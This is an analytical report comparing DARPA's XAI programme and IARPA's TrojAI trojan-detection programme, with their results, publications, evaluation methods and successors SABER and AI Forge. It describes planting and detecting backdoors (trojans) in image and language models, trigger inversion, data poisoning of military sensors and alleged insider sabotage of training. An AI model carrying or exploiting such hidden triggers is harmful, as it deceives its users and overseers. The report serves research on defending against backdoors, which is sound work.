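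| Detectors in the forest | Images, December 2020 | Sentiment, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Small mixed selection | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Team A only | 0.295 | None eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

The number of detectors does not explain the advantage of mixing teams. In the December round, five detectors from three teams did much better than nine from Team B. The researchers also repeated the comparison 1,000 times on random subsets of the models, and the forests that used every team's detectors still did better on average.

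An effect of the detectors' output formats is harder to rule out. Team A's detectors gave only two or three different probabilities, while most of Team C's gave a different one for every model. A forest can make good use of coarse probabilities from one detector and finely graded ones from another, and a single team could have built both kinds of detector. The two rounds were also favourable for this test, because their detectors were, on average, the least similar of the nine rounds.

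The method of combining detectors mattered too. Both studies had seven detectors available in the April 2021 round, but the forest scored 0.203, better than the support vector machine's 0.337. That difference is larger than the improvement Team B's forest gained from adding Team C's detectors.

Having several teams therefore probably improved detection, at least in these two rounds. Reese and colleagues' suggestion that it was "crucial to the success of TrojAI" is too strong, because the test teams built these combinations for their own analysis and the performers had not used them to compete. The result is also about separate teams, not different kinds of organisation, so a programme with three university teams might have had the same benefit. DARPA could not have run a similar study, because its teams' explanations had no common output to combine.

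### Did universities steer the work towards papers?

In early 2025, Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's performers and test teams had produced "a bit more than 150 publications". The final report lists 127 and warns that the list is incomplete. Such a high count could mean that the researchers served the programme well or that they used its money for their own interests. The 35 papers dated 2024, the performers' last year, give some idea of the balance. Sorted by title, they fall into these groups:

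| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Finding or removing trojans | 8 |
| Planting trojans | 6 |
| Other work on trojans, such as surveys and simulations | 4 |
| Other AI security and reliability | 7 |
| General machine learning and software analysis | 10 |

About half of the papers are about trojans, and fewer than a quarter propose a way to find or remove them. Some papers are more relevant than their titles suggest. Research on planting trojans can expose a weakness in detectors, as the work on GRASP did. *LayerCollapse*, from UC San Diego, is about making networks smaller by merging their layers, and the university's trojan-removal method, MergeGuard, also merges layers. According to Reese and colleagues, MergeGuard is up to 17.7 times as fast as other methods.

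Some of the papers furthest from the task came from outside universities. Michael Mahoney of ICSI, an independent institute, co-wrote at least three of the ten general papers, continuing ICSI's earlier pattern. ICSI also had the best single detector on the holdout models in the September 2021 round. University researchers at Purdue built many of the programme's best detectors.

The agencies' choices explain the number of papers better than the mix of performers does. Both agencies left the teams free to publish, which attracted university researchers and produced papers. When an agency demanded something other than papers, university researchers supplied that too. For example, TrojAI's university groups packaged their detectors to run unattended because NIST would not score them otherwise.

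Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more than 18,000 papers because it was unclear how often anyone tested explainable AI on people. DARPA's awards required its mostly academic teams to run such user studies, which involved thousands of participants.

DARPA was less successful in getting integrated software, since much of the public toolkit, XAITK, is a collection of separate contributions. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* mentions a separate one-year effort to create the toolkit's first version. Kitware, the only company on Berkeley's team, has continued to develop the toolkit.

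The toolkit's package for saliency maps also favours "black-box" methods, which do not look inside the model. XAITK explains that testers may not have access to a model's internals. Deep explanation, which many of DARPA's teams had worked on, usually requires that access, so the research could produce good papers but be of little use to a tester who had only a finished system.

Universities therefore probably made papers and separate code releases more likely than a single maintained product. But the agencies could change this through what they required and scored, and a company had to do further work to turn DARPA's research into a more usable toolkit.

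### Did the lack of a leading AI company matter?

TrojAI could not start work on large language models until Meta released LLaMA, and its first test round on such models came 14 months after that release. OpenAI had released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in June 2020, the month of TrojAI's first round. If one of the prime contractors had had its own large models, the programme might have started work on them years earlier.

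But access was not the only obstacle, because TrojAI could have studied other models before LLaMA appeared. OpenAI had published GPT-2's full weights by the end of 2019, and EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, released a language model with six billion parameters in 2021.

TrojAI's test computer could not have handled GPT-3 in any case. NIST began with six graphics processors that had 32 gigabytes of memory each, and gave each detector one of them. It later upgraded to four processors with 40 gigabytes each. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 350 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the four newer processors combined. A round also needed many models, about half of them with trojans, so one copy of GPT-3 would not have been enough.

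Open models also suited IARPA's purpose, because someone who downloads LLaMA is in the same position as the buyer TrojAI was meant to protect. A customer who rents access to a closed model cannot examine its weights, and so could not use most of TrojAI's detectors.

A frontier developer would have been more helpful with threats inside an AI company, though IARPA had not set that problem. Reese and colleagues discuss employees who could tamper with training, and cite news reports that a ByteDance intern had allegedly sabotaged a model's training. Only a company that trains large models can study this problem under realistic conditions.

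The XAI programme had even less to gain from such a partner. When its proposals were due in November 2016, OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist. The programme ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Its teams could work on images and games with publicly available networks such as ResNet-50.

The lack of a frontier developer explains little about the research before 2022 but may explain more about the work afterwards. IARPA could have looked for a partner with larger models when it added TrojAI's second phase that year, but it kept its four prime contractors. The final report lists larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

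### Did evaluation matter more than the performers?

SRI worked on related techniques under both programmes, so it offers a rough comparison. For DARPA, it built systems that had to help people by showing them which parts of a picture had influenced an answer. For IARPA, it also measured how much each part of an input affected a model's answer, but used the results to train software that had to separate clean models from trojaned ones without human help. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 for this kind of detector on PDF malware filters.

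TrojAI's leaderboard also affected what its teams tried. They settled on weight analysis and trigger inversion, and put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors to each round. The test teams noticed that once a team had met a round's target, it tended to submit more experimental techniques, which scored worse. That suggests teams had riskier ideas, but the target discouraged them from trying those ideas earlier.

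After the teams had converged on two methods, the testers changed the task to detection with few or no example models, and the research changed in response. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then tests whether they differ from it in ways that suggest a trojan. Most teams were also able to adapt their existing methods to the new task.

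DARPA's teams kept a wider range of approaches, but their results were hard to compare because they ran separate studies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Georgia Tech paper published the year after the programme ended, describes the same problem across the field. Even studies that tested explanations on people usually took "a narrow look at a single method or use-case". The paper calls for standard measures and experimental procedures.

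Much of the difference in evaluation between the two programmes may come from the problems they studied rather than from their evaluators. A tester who plants a trojan knows the right answer for every model, which makes a leaderboard easy to run, but no such answer exists for whether an explanation is good.

TrojAI's teams might also have converged without a leaderboard. Someone who has only a finished model can do little besides examine its weights or run it on inputs. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion method from outside the programme, dates from 2019, before the performers started work.

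The choice of performers clearly affected the quality of the results. In the first ensemble study, all the teams faced the same tests in each of the nine rounds, and the Purdue group had the best single detector on the holdout models in six rounds. If IARPA had not funded that group, TrojAI's best results would probably have been noticeably worse.

#### What the AI companies did instead

Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the computations inside a trained network, developed largely at AI companies in the same years. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described small "circuits" of connected neurons in image networks. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model, and its *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models.

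These researchers had no outside evaluator like NIST and could study their employer's own large models. Their work is some evidence that access to such models matters, although most of it came too late for the XAI programme. They could also choose their own questions, so access alone may not explain their work.

TrojAI's test teams tried some of the same techniques late in the programme. They found that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could detect trojan behaviour in language models. The signal was often strongest in the early to middle layers. Isolating the features of a particular trojan with sparse autoencoders was harder unless the researchers had labelled examples.

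#### Did explainability research miss what safety needs?

Some researchers think much of the work on explanation, including work at universities, was of little use for finding dangerous faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), for example, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that interpretability tools had rarely found previously unknown faults, partly because most of them examine a model only on data the user already has. A trojan's trigger is unlikely to be in that data.

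To test the tools, the researchers planted 12 trojans in an image network and tried 16 methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. The methods often failed to reveal the trojan even on pictures that contained the trigger, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use them as a safety check. This objection differs from Rudin's, since the inherently readable models she recommends are not available for most image and language tasks.

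One reply is that DARPA had a different purpose, which was to help users know when to rely on a system. Most of a system's mistakes are ones nobody planted. Carnegie Mellon's tool for examining poisoned classifiers also shows that work on explanation could help people find triggers, at least in image models.

University researchers also contributed to mechanistic interpretability. David Bau, who helped develop network dissection at MIT, worked with Kevin Meng and others on a 2022 method for locating and changing individual facts in a language model. The Software Engineering Institute's method of planting trojans in TrojAI builds on this kind of editing. Government-funded and academic work therefore overlapped with the companies' research more than the criticism implies.

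TrojAI had the opposite gap, because its detectors gave a probability without explaining it. The test teams later experimented with turning image triggers into pictures and captions that a person could understand. Their method recognised a fork, but described a jaguar as a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The final report recommends that future methods produce findings that make sense to human operators. IARPA's original rules had given performers little reason to work on this, so here the evaluation seems to have shaped the research more than the performers did.

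### Why two programmes cannot settle the question

The programmes differed in their performers, evaluators, research problems, agencies, budgets and dates, and any of these differences could have affected the others. IARPA's research problem, for instance, helped determine both the tests it could run and the security researchers it attracted.

Neither agency has published the proposals it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell what a different set of teams would have offered. The main accounts, by Gunning and colleagues and by Reese and colleagues, also come from people with a stake in the outcome.

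A better test would give similar teams the same problem under different kinds of evaluation. DARPA could have tried this by giving some of its question-answering teams common tests and letting the others design their own.

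## What outlasted the programmes, and who performs and manages their successors?

Both programmes left software or data that anyone can still download, but there is no public evidence that a defence or intelligence agency uses any of it in operations. DARPA has since started several related programmes. Of these, AI Forge is the closest to a successor for both. It funds university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. As of late November 2026, DARPA does not appear to have named any winners.

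### The explanation toolkit

Kitware led the creation of the XAI programme's public toolkit, according to the company's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022). The toolkit's saliency map package has the clearest later history. Hu, Tunison and two colleagues, all at Kitware, presented it to AI researchers in *Xaitk-Saliency* (2023). So the toolkit, which began with code from many teams, seems to depend largely on one company.

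The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for later work on the package, according to XAITK's documentation. This is the best evidence that another part of the Defense Department wanted the programme's results, but it doesn't show that anyone used the package to test a system that later went into service.

It is unclear whether Kitware still maintains the package in 2026. The code and documentation are online, and users can install it with a single command. It explains models that classify or compare images, find objects in them or act on them, so it is less useful to an agency buying a language model. The office that paid for it has also been renamed. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that experts wanted the renamed office to tell the public more, as the CDAO had done.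 Any later use of the toolkit may be harder to trace.

### TrojAI's models and leaderboard

IARPA's programme page still links to TrojAI's models, leaderboard and final report. The competition seems to have ended, since the last round on NIST's list dates from December 2024, the month the performers finished. Anyone who uses the early models may need an old version of PyTorch.

NIST has since added to the collection with *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a release of models that the testers had trained but left out of the official rounds. NIST warns that some may be badly trained and tells users to check each model's accompanying records. The models are useful for studying trojans that work only some of the time. Reese and colleagues report that, in one experiment with them, detectors built for a question-answering round did almost as well on weak trojans as on strong ones. The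 median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, a much better result than the one for large language models.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's data "really seems to be a standard" in research on poisoning attacks. His example was the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which had no part in the programme. Its researchers used the data to develop a kind of firewall for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and presented the work at Black Hat, a computer security conference. This example comes from Reese himself, a manager with an interest in showing that the programme had an effect.

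### Operational use

IARPA wanted TrojAI to deliver software that agencies could easily add to their systems and run before deploying a model. In early 2025, Reese still spoke of this as a hope. He thought users could start integrating some of the methods "today if we needed to", and that some of the teams might form companies, though he could not say which. He also wanted a commercial or government "anti-virus" for models already in service, and an independent laboratory to check AI products before the government bought them.

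A year later, Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations set up an "AI Red Team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body to test models for critical systems. Such checks were therefore probably not yet routine.

The evidence for the XAI programme is no stronger. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) had a page about the programme in 2022, but it described only what DARPA hoped to achieve. Intelligence agencies rarely publicise their tools, so some of this work may be in use without any public record.

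### Where some of the people went

Patrick Shafto, who led the Rutgers team in the XAI programme, joined DARPA in 2023 and took charge of AI Quantified, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. Matt Turek became deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2022.

Others moved further from the agencies. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee the next month. David Bau, who helped develop network dissection as a student at MIT, became a professor at Northeastern University. He leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that lets researchers examine the internals of models too large for them to run themselves. Jeff Alstott, TrojAI's first manager, later worked at the White House and RAND.

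These careers are weak evidence of what the programmes achieved. Kolter was already an established researcher when he worked on the XAI programme, and Bau's group had released network dissection before the programme's work began. Shafto's move is the most closely connected, since he had spent four years working for DARPA on a related problem, but even he might have become a programme manager without that award.

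### SABER and other DARPA programmes

Reese and colleagues write that "other programs at DARPA and IARPA" intend to continue TrojAI's work, but do not name those programmes. GARD, a DARPA programme on defending AI against deceptive inputs, is an unlikely candidate because it began in 2020 and ran alongside TrojAI. Intel and Georgia Tech worked together on GARD, and Two Six Technologies built its test platform.

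Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the more recent SABER programme. He presented it to bidders in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Like TrojAI, SABER deals with poisoned data, but its performers attack working systems instead of inspecting a finished model for tampering. DARPA says that most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what an enemy could do in the field.

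Three awards are public. BAE Systems won $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million in early 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. Kitware was a subcontractor in the XAI programme and is now a prime contractor. None of these announcements names an independent evaluator.

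The performers' targets are ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. Some attacks are physical, such as an object that confuses a camera, while others use hacking or electronic warfare. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether fooling one sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied that the attackers would have to consider several. DARPA also plans to give the attackers varying amounts of information about the target, to find out how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

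DARPA intends to combine SABER's performers into one red team. When a bidder asked whether a group that knew only hacking could compete, DARPA said it could because other winners would supply the missing skills. IARPA had also wanted a single team for TrojAI, but ranked the performers' detectors separately on a public leaderboard. SABER's performers have a better reason to cooperate because they must attack the same vehicles together.

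A third DARPA programme, CLARA, is closer to the XAI programme's work on interpretable models because it combines machine learning with reasoning by rules. It was still taking proposals in April 2026. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes plans for competitive hackathons in which teams would compare their systems and check whether the systems work together. The XAI programme had dropped its own plan for a common comparison.

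### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The resulting programme is AI Forge, which Matthew Marge manages for DARPA.

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026, where it asked eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies what to study. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, which NSF announced along with a call for universities to describe what they could do. The call also reached people who work on AI alignment through *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses.

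Several of the challenges take up problems that the two earlier programmes ran into. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for applicants, asks for evidence of which internal mechanisms cause a decision, because many current methods show only that a feature and a decision are correlated. It warns that automatic explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. A challenge on provenance takes up TrojAI's concern with models from unknown sources. Provenance here means a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from and what has changed since the last version, and the record would have to cover code and training data written by other AI systems.

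Applicants go through a more commercial process than the earlier programmes used. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's online platform, sets out the steps:

1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
2. A Governing Council picks the teams that will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council chooses the winners.
4. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, negotiates a subcontract with each one.
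5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

In the first cycle, each project's budget was limited to $1.5 million, not counting computing time and access to AI models, which teams request separately. Providing these could remove an obstacle that kept TrojAI's teams from the largest language models, although DARPA has not said publicly which companies will give access to which models, or how much of a model's internals researchers will see.

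GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including all seven universities that led XAI teams and all but one, Boston University, of the seven that worked under TrojAI's primes. Membership only makes a university eligible to apply, and the same page shows no active projects. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* included a second set of nine challenges and a new research area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. It also used a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The programme is thus under way, but it has no published results to judge it by.

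### What the successors changed

| | XAI programme | TrojAI | SABER | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the teams | Universities, companies and non-profits | Companies and non-profits | Companies, in the three known awards | Universities and military academies only |
| Length of the work | Four years | More than four years, after an extension | Two years for Kitware | 12 months |
| Known size of awards | About $6.5 million to $8 million | Not public | $3.9 million to $4.7 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
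| How performers show results | User studies that the teams ran themselves | Blind tests at NIST | Joint attacks on vehicles and aircraft | Demonstration to the Governing Council |

Under AI Forge, DARPA still expects open research and asks for permissive software licences. The universities are subcontractors to a non-profit, Riverside Research, as they were to SRI in TrojAI. But Riverside Research's role is to administer the awards, so the researchers' own universities will lead the projects, which they did not do in TrojAI.

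The rules on who may take part are much stricter. Federally funded research centres and university-affiliated ones cannot join even as subcontractors, whereas the earlier calls allowed exceptions. Only American institutions can apply, and a project's leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. Amsterdam and Edinburgh were partners in the XAI programme, and a team with similar partners would now face more obstacles.

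The short awards are a bigger change for the research itself. DARPA scheduled the XAI teams' first formal evaluation for months 14 to 16, by which time an AI Forge project will be over. A team could still run one good user study in a year, but it would have little time to revise its system and test it again. But DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, so it can respond to new kinds of AI much faster than TrojAI did.

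AI Forge's published procedure also has no equivalent of NIST's blind tests. The council that chooses the projects watches the final demonstrations, and its members may find it hard to admit that they chose badly. DARPA does want researchers to measure their methods against demanding benchmarks, and its partner at NIST could run independent tests. If that partner does not, a method could persuade the council without anyone outside the team having checked that it works.
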